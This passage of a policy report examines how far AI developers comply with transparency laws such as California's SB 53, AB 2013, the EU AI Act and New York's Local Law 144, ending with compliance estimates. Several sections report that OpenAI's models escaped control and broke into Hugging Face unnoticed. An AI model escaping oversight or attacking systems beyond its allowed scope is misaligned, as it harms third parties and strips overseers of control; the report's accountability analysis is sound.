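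Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful wording before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

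OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but applied the cyber safeguards anyway. OpenAI also had no definitive test of autonomy, yet it concluded that the model fell short of the threshold and didn't need the extra safeguards. A company that settles doubts about danger in favor of caution would have applied those safeguards too, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework.

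A court would probably first have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied. It is less clear that the exception would excuse a failure to follow the framework, which is a separate violation.

OpenAI could have settled the question for later models by revising the text, but Zhu's list shows no new version of the Preparedness Framework between February and the summer. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts again asked whether the company had properly put in place its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale internal use. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by late August because of the incident.

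### The missing risk tiers

The September dispute concerned a different document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI described it as applying parts of its existing approach in a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations". In it, the company commits to assessing every new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also commits to giving each model a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards.

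OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, the system cards for these models had no tiers and no sections for the four categories. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in the year. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that companies choose their own rules under the act and only have to follow them.

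OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and it said the newer document explained how those practices fit particular legal requirements. On this view, the Preparedness results count as the promised assessments.

That answer is most convincing for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating in the Preparedness Framework, "critical", which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. A reader learns at least as much from that rating as from a tier number. The answer is least convincing for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project.

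If OpenAI never assessed the models for loss of control, it broke a promise in its framework. If it assessed them but left out the results, it probably had to publish a summary, because SB 53 counts a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's best defense would be that another test it published covered the same risk.

Harmful manipulation isn't among the main catastrophic risks that the act names, so failing to assess it would less clearly breach the transparency report duty. The failure would still break OpenAI's own promise.

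The second accusation is easier to check than the first, because anyone can search a system card for the word "tier", while judging the first requires an opinion on a disputed sentence and on a model's abilities. The staff who wrote the system cards may simply have worked from the older framework. OpenAI published the most severe rating on its scale for Astra, so it was not generally hiding bad news. But after July, loss of control was also the most embarrassing subject for the company. The published documents don't show which explanation is right.

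Anthropic also keeps two frameworks, one it developed voluntarily and one drafted to match the law's language. A company with two frameworks can test its models under one while making its legal promises in the other. It would help if developers stated in each transparency report which framework they had followed and where to find each promised result.

### What the attorney general has done

In February the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws on AI transparency and safety, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation of GPT-5.3-Codex. It has since acted against OpenAI over a different matter, the intrusion at Hugging Face, announcing a formal investigation in August. In late September it served OpenAI with a subpoena and said that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law,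 according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

California sued OpenAI in mid-November. Attorney General Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes this as an accusation of deceptive safety claims.

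The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint could still include an argument based on SB 53, because unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes. There is no public sign so far of a penalty under SB 53 itself.

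An investigator can look beyond the published documents, and the complaint includes allegations that a watchdog could not have discovered by comparing system cards with a framework. The state alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and that by its own account it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

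California acted much faster than the FDA usually has. It sued about four months after the intrusion, while the FDA took two years just to warn Acceleron. But unlike the omission of a risk tier, the intrusion had a victim and worldwide publicity, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the state will act against developers whose documents are missing or lack detail.

### The European record

Public documents show less about compliance in Europe, because under the code of practice the full record goes to the AI Office. Signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months, send the Office each update within five business days and attach a changelog explaining how and why they changed the text, according to Zhu. Only the Office can tell from its files how many of these updates and model reports have arrived since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and how many were on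 time. A count based on companies' websites would miss most of the documents they must submit.

Some developers appear to have written their published frameworks for both jurisdictions. OpenAI organizes its governance framework around "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, and Anthropic divides its compliance framework into four systemic risk categories. In March, Anthropic added its first tiers for harmful manipulation.

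Mistral, which the Future of Life Institute calls the top European AI company, had not published a full framework and received an F for it. This is not in itself a breach of the code. A company that publishes nothing could have filed everything with the Office, or nothing at all.

The Office is better placed than anyone in California to check revisions. If signatories send it every update, it has the changelogs and every version of each framework, including versions a company has since removed from its website. It could then calculate Zhu's measure for every signatory without asking for more information. The code's requirement is somewhat better than California's, because a company has to state how it changed its framework as well as why. But a company might satisfy it with a line such as "made safeguard requirements less prescriptive".

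### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

In August, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53. It asked for the act to be extended to models in training and evaluation, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A year earlier, it had lobbied against the bill and warned Governor Gavin Newsom that young companies often couldn't absorb the costs of compliance.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, suggested that the request might serve OpenAI's commercial interests. He argued in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the new rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. OpenAI had said that its stronger security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura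 added that the protections might still be necessary.

The moat argument is limited because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. Most of the start-ups Kimura had in mind would be exempt unless the legislature also widened the law's coverage. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to look responsible to regulators and investors a month after its models had attacked another company. The state announced its investigation in the same month. OpenAI would also avoid bearing the cost of better security alone if the same rule bound its competitors.

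The changes OpenAI asked for would not have settled either dispute with the Midas Project. More monitoring would help the company and the state discover incidents, but it would not make a developer publish the results it promised or explain why it considered a safeguard unnecessary.

Zhu would require companies to publish a list of every material change to a commitment, along with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text, and a marked-up copy would be enough. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the markings showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear. This would take developers little work, since any word processor can compare two files. But a company could mark hundreds of trivial edits and leave readers to find the few material changes.

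Critics of the act also want someone to check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Ziosi and colleagues are more favorable, describing the approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check the claims. But they think California must build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers now works at the state office that receives incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI.

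### What the same companies did voluntarily

Large developers published most of these documents before any law required them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, and four more made the same promise later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, so at most 60 percent of the twenty had kept their promise. Seven of the twelve first published within 15 days of one another in February 2025, apparently to meet a common deadline.

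All eight American companies in the table above were among the twelve. Before SB 53 took effect, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies it would cover were "basically already doing these things". Their nearly complete record of publishing frameworks in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the law works. A covered company that had refused to publish a framework voluntarily would be a better test, but none is easy to identify.

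Some companies published frameworks that they had not fully put into practice. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that five companies had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Two reported that they had put most of their framework into practice, one was still doing so, and it was unclear how far the other two had got.

The frameworks had little substance from the beginning. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Low scores were to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that combined the best parts of all twelve documents would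 have scored 54 percent, which suggests that most developers could have promised much more by adopting what others had already published.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often kept discretion over important decisions by using phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to consider something. SB 53 made the frameworks enforceable without requiring firmer language, so a developer that makes vague promises runs less legal risk than one that makes exact ones.

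The act could even have encouraged companies to weaken their frameworks, but the timing of the changes doesn't suggest that it did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models come close to a danger limit, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 78 percent of those made before the act took effect weakened the commitment, compared with 72 percent of those made afterward. Companies may have started to weaken their promises in anticipation of the law, but competition would also explain the pattern.

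Unannounced edits also happened before the act. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework without changing the version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the replacement covered only models that would exceed them. Under SB 53, a large developer that narrowed its framework this way would have to justify the change publicly.

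The law has prompted some changes, although other pressures may have contributed. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control. Since late 2025, Meta's overall grade in the safety index has risen from D to D+, while OpenAI's has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. Anthropic has stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. These grades also reflect matters unrelated to disclosure.

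The legal duty's largest effect has been on what critics can do when a developer breaks a promise. Before 2026, a watchdog that found a gap between a company's framework and a system card could only embarrass the company. Now it can allege a violation that carries a fine, and OpenAI has had to explain publicly twice in one year how it interprets its own rules.

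## Other laws requiring public records about algorithms

SB 53 was one of two California disclosure laws for AI developers that took effect on January 1, 2026. The other, AB 2013, requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train their models. The European Union has a similar rule and also requires online platforms to publish a reason for each moderation decision. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software. These laws resemble SB 53 more than the trial-reporting laws do, and the two on training data apply to many of the same companies as SB 53.

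### California's training data summaries

AB 2013 applies to anyone, regardless of company size, who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California, and it covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their own websites before they release a system or a substantial update. The summary must cover 12 topics, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and when the developer collected the data and first used them.

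The best-known companies all posted summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had done so by January 2026, when *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first responses. xAI also posted one, although it was suing to block the law. Nobody seems to have counted how many smaller developers posted summaries, and there is no list of those developers to count from.

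The documents contain very little information. OpenAI's short summary touches on each of the 12 topics, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but it describes the data only as public material, data from partners, information from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Google wrote one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail. Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the three documents was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

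Even the most detailed summary has obvious gaps. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project compared it with the statute in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Anthropic gave the number of data points as "billions of tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), which Johnston thinks is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. For the dates of collection, it referred readers to its system cards, but the card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company's latest public model at the time, didn't give them. It also wrote that the datasets may include consumer information to the extent that their sources do, which would be true of any dataset.

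A detection program also rated the whole document as AI-generated. If a busy office can produce a legally required document in minutes, it has less reason to miss the deadline, but also less reason to find out the facts before publishing. Neglectful AI developers may therefore publish more records with little useful information, whereas neglectful trial sponsors mostly failed to publish records at all.

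It would be hard to prove that any of these summaries breaks the law. The bill first required "a description" of the data, but legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" after opponents raised concerns about trade secrets and vague definitions. They also let developers give the number of data points as a general range. The act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, and as of January the attorney general had issued no guidance, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Goodwin expected other developers to model their summaries on those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the first companies to publish may have set a low standard for everyone else.

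AB 2013 has no penalty clause. The state would probably have to sue under its unfair competition law, where the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A private plaintiff would have to show that the missing disclosure itself caused a financial loss, which is difficult. But a developer that names its sources may help copyright owners sue it, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. A company that compared only these sums would publish as little as possible.

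Shen and colleagues found a similar weakness in American food labels, which AI transparency advocates often treat as an example to follow. When the FDA tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Training data summaries are harder to check than vitamin content, because nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what data it was trained on. Safety reports should be somewhat easier to check, since outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the released model.

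Food producers also over-reported when the United States required labels to disclose sesame, an allergen. More products listed it as an ingredient because a producer was less likely to be penalized for declaring sesame than for leaving it out. An AI developer can protect itself in a similar way by writing "may include copyrighted material", which tells the reader almost nothing.

### xAI's challenge in court

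xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak, in violation of the Fifth and First Amendments to the US Constitution. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18. It had not ruled by November 28, so the duty to publish still applies.

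The outcome also matters for safety reports. The trade secret argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. But Sokhansanj warns that if courts accepted the free speech argument, it would call both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act into question. Courts have generally been more tolerant of laws that make companies disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information.

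A November ruling on climate disclosure may indicate which disclosures the Ninth Circuit would let states require. The court let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If judges are more skeptical of making companies disclose judgments about risk than measurements, SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments would be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a release date or a test score.

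### The European form for training data

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish much the same information on a standard form. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. On the six-page form, developers describe each type of source, including public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. They also explain how they dealt with limits on copying and removed illegal content.

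For months, hardly any developer published a summary of its training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an exhaustive search that had found five summaries by January 12, none of them from a major developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

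On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by the same researchers, now lists 80 summaries, including some from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Part of the rise reflects new models and growing familiarity with the form. But three of these companies had posted their California summaries by January, so they could probably have filled in the European form long before they did. The approaching threat of fines is the most likely reason they eventually complied. The possible fine is also far larger than any a trial sponsor has faced, and the Office is already investigating.

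The Lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Judging by the two lists, developers have published about 63 percent of the summaries. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some of the 80 published summaries cover older models and aren't due yet, one summary can cover several models, and the Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Large companies account for many of the 46, including Google with 14, Anthropic with 6 and OpenAI with 4. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the Lab found none for Sol and Terra, two other models in the same family.

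Small and open developers wrote the best summaries. The French company Pleias received an A+ for both transparency and usefulness, and the Swiss AI Initiative received an A and an A+ for its first model. The Lab has graded 21 summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and none got more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness. The grades measure how well a summary would serve someone trying to enforce their rights, so a low grade doesn't prove a violation.

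Developers report the amount of training text on a form by choosing one of three bands, the highest of which is anything above 10 trillion tokens. In a post on a personal blog, Maynard examined 11 filings and found six in that band. These included the filings for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for a Hugging Face model with only three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The band is still more informative than "billions of tokens" would be, but it doesn't distinguish the largest models from some of the smallest.

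### Audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and applicants have received notice.

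*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view a few months later. For the study, 155 trained students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and job listings. Of 391 employers, they found 18 that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5 percent) had posted an audit.

We can't calculate a compliance rate from this, because nobody knows how many of the employers used software that the law covers. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. So two employers can use the same program, and only one may need an audit. When the researchers asked employers about their duties, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The researchers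 use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or never had to follow it.

Some employers apparently kept their audits private, since auditors in a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad audit can be legally risky because, under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 can invite an investigation or a lawsuit. If software advances 50 of every 100 men but only 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.7. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students began their search.

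The maximum fine of $1,500 a day is about $550,000 a year, which is substantial for most employers, but the city has to find a violation first. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The city relied on complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. When auditors phoned the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, three quarters of their calls never reached the right department.

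Applicants had little chance of complaining, since most would not know that software had screened them. The department also struggled to spot violations when an employer disclosed neither its use of AI nor an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. A regulator that reports high compliance may not be checking carefully, as the European trial regulators' counts of unread PDFs also suggest. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

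### Reasons for moderation decisions

Of the records that laws already require on a large scale, those under the EU's Digital Services Act are the closest to a decision log. When an online platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send a copy, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. The largest platforms have done this since September 2023. Each record has fixed fields for the type of restriction, the legal or contractual ground, and whether software found the content or made the decision.

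Platforms send most of these records automatically because there are too many to enter by hand. The eight largest social media platforms submitted 353 million records in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analyzed all of them and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent and that X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies.

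So automation did more to prevent missing records than wrong ones. But the shared format made errors easier to find, and the researchers could check the database against the platforms' separate reports. The public has no similar document to check an AI developer's transparency report against. In California, the closest equivalent is the confidential summary of internal-use risks, which only the state can compare with what the developer publishes.

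The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency duties in the same act, two years after it opened proceedings. The fine concerned misleading account checkmarks, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data, but not the statements of reasons. It is much easier to prove that a website lacks a function than to prove that one statement among hundreds of millions is false.

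These statements are also less detailed than a decision log should be. A field can record that a post broke a platform's rule on harassment, but not why a moderator thought a borderline joke counted as harassment. If a law let AI developers report in the same way, a typical entry might read "assessed, threshold not reached" and leave out how close the model came to the threshold and who disagreed.

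### Governments' lists of their own AI

Public bodies don't sell drugs and usually have few trade secrets in their own software, so their reporting helps show how much nonreporting happens without a commercial motive. In the United States, a 2020 executive order told most federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined 23 agencies in 2023. Twenty had reported a total of about 1,200 uses of AI, but only five agencies had given complete information about every use.

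The British government announced in February 2024 that its departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the announcement. The government has published more records since that report.

New York City's Local Law 35 similarly requires the city to report its agencies' algorithmic tools every year. A state audit noted that the city relies on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson replied that the March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools. But the increase could mean that agencies reported more carefully or that they used more AI, and nobody can tell which without an independent count.

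Universities and hospitals have the worst record among trial sponsors, and these governments also did not fully comply with rules they wrote for themselves. In both cases, neglect is a more likely explanation than concealment. Large AI developers have less excuse for neglect because they have more money and staff than most city agencies, but they also have more information they would want to conceal.

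### Scope and form

The table compares these duties with SB 53's transparency report by the form of the record and how an outsider could learn that one is due.

| Law | Record | Can outsiders tell that one is due? | Form | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Training data summary | Yes, for a new public system; less clearly for an update | Free text | Developer's website |
| EU AI Act | Training data summary | Yes, for most new models | Standard form | Developer's website |
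| Local Law 144 | Bias audit | No; it depends on the weight the employer gives the software | Tables of ratios | Employer's website |
| Digital Services Act | Reason for each moderation decision | The affected user can | Fixed fields, mostly sent automatically | Central public database |
| Local Law 35 | List of city tools | Rarely | Yearly report | City's report |
| SB 53 | Transparency report | Yes, for a flagship release; less clearly for an update | Free text | Developer's website |

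Companies seem to publish much more reliably when outsiders can see that a record is due. The best-known developers posted AB 2013 summaries almost immediately, even though the fines were trivial. Outsiders notice when these developers release a chatbot, so they can tell that a summary is due. Few of the employers in the New York sample posted an audit, and an employer can avoid Local Law 144 by saying that a recruiter makes the final decision. The two groups also differ in many other ways, and some of those employers did not have to post an audit.

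SB 53 has duties of both kinds. A large developer can hardly deny that it released its flagship model, but it has some discretion over whether an update counts as substantial or a change to its framework counts as material. Local Law 144 is the better guide to compliance with the duties that depend on those judgments.

The evidence on whether forms work better than free text is less clear. Many companies owed training data summaries in both California and Europe, and they published the vague California version first and the more demanding European one only as fines approached. Developers comply most readily when the requirements are light. The European form made the summaries easier to compare, but the largest developers still got mediocre grades on it, so a form alone will not make a reluctant company disclose much.

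Shen and colleagues recommend a common format and a single website where every covered company submits its disclosures. Developers could send much of a decision log automatically, including the release date, the version tested, the list of assessments, the scores and the thresholds. Someone would still have to explain in writing why the company judged the model safe enough to release, and someone else would have to read that explanation.

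## Estimating how far AI developers will comply

Compliance rates under the trial and algorithm laws are a starting point for a forecast, but AI developers differ from the average trial sponsor in size, in what they report and in who can see that a report is missing. The estimates below therefore start from the rates of the most similar sponsors and adjust for each difference separately.

### The closest match among trial sponsors

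A large AI developer most resembles a large drug company. Both employ lawyers to deal with regulators, and both have to report often enough to need a routine. In the 2018 European data, the sponsors with the most trials had reported results for 77.9 percent of their trials that were due, while universities and other non-commercial sponsors had reported 11 percent.

The academic figure should count for much less, because its most likely cause is a shortage of staff. Large developers can afford a compliance office, and advisers are already telling them how to run one. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, recommends a version-controlled framework and a working group of legal, research and security staff.

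The academic record is still somewhat relevant to companies that have only just become large. SB 53 measures revenue over the preceding calendar year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers* (2025), so a developer that first passes the threshold in 2026 takes on the heavier duties in 2027, with little experience of them.

Drug companies also have a reason to report trial results because they need the FDA to approve their next product and want to stay on good terms with it. AI developers don't have this reason, since they don't need California's approval to release a model.

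### Lessons from other industries

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known comparison between AI and older industries. Governor Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed the stricter predecessor of SB 53. The report draws on the history of tobacco and oil companies that hid what they knew. For example, ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty.

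Bommasani and colleagues caution that they do not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco and fossil fuel companies to AI companies, and that no two such situations are entirely parallel. Some people who commented on their draft objected more strongly to the comparison. They argued that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies were, because AI companies already publish safety reports, system cards and scaling policies voluntarily.

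The critics have a point about tobacco. A case chosen because a company hid its research can show how concealment works, but not how common it is. Trial registries are better evidence on that question because researchers can count every sponsor, including those that report their results as required.

But the critics' examples mostly show that AI companies post documents, and are little evidence of what the documents contain. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which major developers, the same companies the critics considered cooperative, scored an average of 47 percent for transparency about risks and 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce them.

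*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with international rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills failed and that those that became law match what the industry already does. If so, developers should find it easy to post what the laws require.

Bommasani and colleagues also point to low compliance with some requirements to report harms, such as vaccine reactions. They suggest that reporting works better when the people who must report share an interest in catching the problem. A developer may want its competitors to hear about a new kind of cyberattack, but it gains little by publishing its own model's bad test results.

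### Differences that help and hinder

AI developers have several advantages over drug companies. There are only a few large developers, reporters follow all of them, and a transparency report is due on a day that the developer publicly announces. The report is also partly a by-product of the launch, because a system card can serve as the report. A trial sponsor, by contrast, has to return to its data up to a year after the main measurements, when the team may have moved on.

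The disadvantages mostly affect what the documents contain. An AI developer reports against a safety framework that it writes itself and that nobody has to approve. A trial sponsor also writes its own protocol, but regulators and ethics committees review it before the trial starts, and the American rule prescribes the form of the results. SB 53 lets large developers choose which assessments to promise, but it also requires them to summarize the results. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

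This can penalize a developer for promising more. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to publish "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major releases, with redactions or summaries where necessary (quoted in Stelling et al.). SB 53 does not itself require developers to publish that reasoning, but it requires OpenAI to follow its framework. A competitor that made no such promise can leave out its reasoning and still comply.

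AI models also change much faster than trial results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that even an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its system. A transparency report can go out of date just as quickly, and the developer has a large say in whether an adjustment is substantial enough to need a new one. Outsiders can't see developers' internal decisions, and developers can cite security as a reason to withhold details, which few trial sponsors could do.

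The advantages thus mainly make documents more likely to appear on time, while the disadvantages make them more likely to be incomplete. A single compliance rate would not separate timeliness from completeness, so the estimate has three parts.

### How the estimate works

The share of due records that fully comply is

*full compliance = share posted × share of those on time × share of those complete*.

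The study of CTIS, the newer European trial registry, provides starting values. Sponsors had posted a scientific document for 80 percent of due trials. Between 62 and 89 percent of those documents met the deadline. At the midpoint, about 76 percent were on time, and 82 percent of the on-time documents belonged to trials with full results. Multiplying the three gives

0.80 × 0.76 × 0.82 ≈ 0.50,

which matches the share of trials that the study found fully compliant. The posting rate is also close to the 77.9 percent for large sponsors on the older register, so it is a reasonable starting point for large developers.

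We estimate compliance as of December 31, 2027, for the records that SB 53 requires from large frontier developers during that year. The ranges are our own judgment, and a careful count could prove them wrong.

A record counts as posted if anyone can read it on the developer's website, except that the confidential summaries of internal-use risks count as posted if the state has received them. A record is on time if it was posted by the legal deadline. To be complete, it must address every item the act lists in terms specific to that company or model, and contain every result that the developer promised in its own framework to include. A record with redactions can still be complete if the developer gives a legitimate reason for them.

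The table gives a central estimate for each rate, with a range in parentheses. The last column is rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

| Duty | Posted or filed | On time, if posted | Complete, if on time | Fully compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 96% (92–99) | 93% (85–98) | 70% (50–85) | 60% (40–80) |
| Transparency report | 87% (80–95) | 93% (88–97) | 50% (35–65) | 40% (25–60) |
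| Reasons for framework changes | 80% (65–90) | 95% (88–99) | 45% (25–65) | 35% (15–60) |
| Summary of internal-use risks, sent to the state | 85% (65–97) | 80% (65–95) | 50% (25–70) | 35% (10–65) |

Each range in the last column runs from the product of the three low figures to the product of the three high ones. The three rates probably vary together, because a company that misses deadlines is also likely to write poor reports. If they varied independently, these ranges would be too wide.

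These estimates assume that SB 53 stays in force as written. CSIS notes that the federal government wants a national framework that could override state laws. California might also widen the act. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote it, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face. New duties would require records that developers have no routine for yet.

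### Safety frameworks

The estimated posting rate rises from 80 to 96 percent because the eight best-known American developers all have a framework online. The remaining 4 percent allows for companies that have just become large or that dispute whether the law covers them. The estimated on-time rate rises from 76 to 93 percent because most of these frameworks are already in place. Newly covered companies are the most likely to be late.

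The estimate for completeness falls from 82 to 70 percent. Six of the eight developers published a new or revised framework between December 2025 and July 2026, while Amazon's and NVIDIA's frameworks dated from before the act. If those two each lacked a required subject, 75 percent of the eight frameworks would be complete. If a third also lacked one, 63 percent would be complete. The 70 percent estimate lies between these figures.

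The range is wide because the act doesn't specify how much a developer must write about each subject. Ziosi and colleagues note that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks must be. If the state accepts a paragraph per subject, nearly every framework will pass.

### Transparency reports

Flagship models and minor releases need separate posting rates. Suppose that 60 percent of the reports due in 2027 concern flagship models, and that developers post 98 percent of those. The other 40 percent concern smaller models and substantial updates. The best precedent for them is the European duty to summarize training data, where developers had published about 63 percent of the summaries that seemed to be due. A rate of 70 percent is more likely for safety reports, because large developers have published system cards for years. The combined rate is

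0.60 × 98 + 0.40 × 70 ≈ 87 percent.

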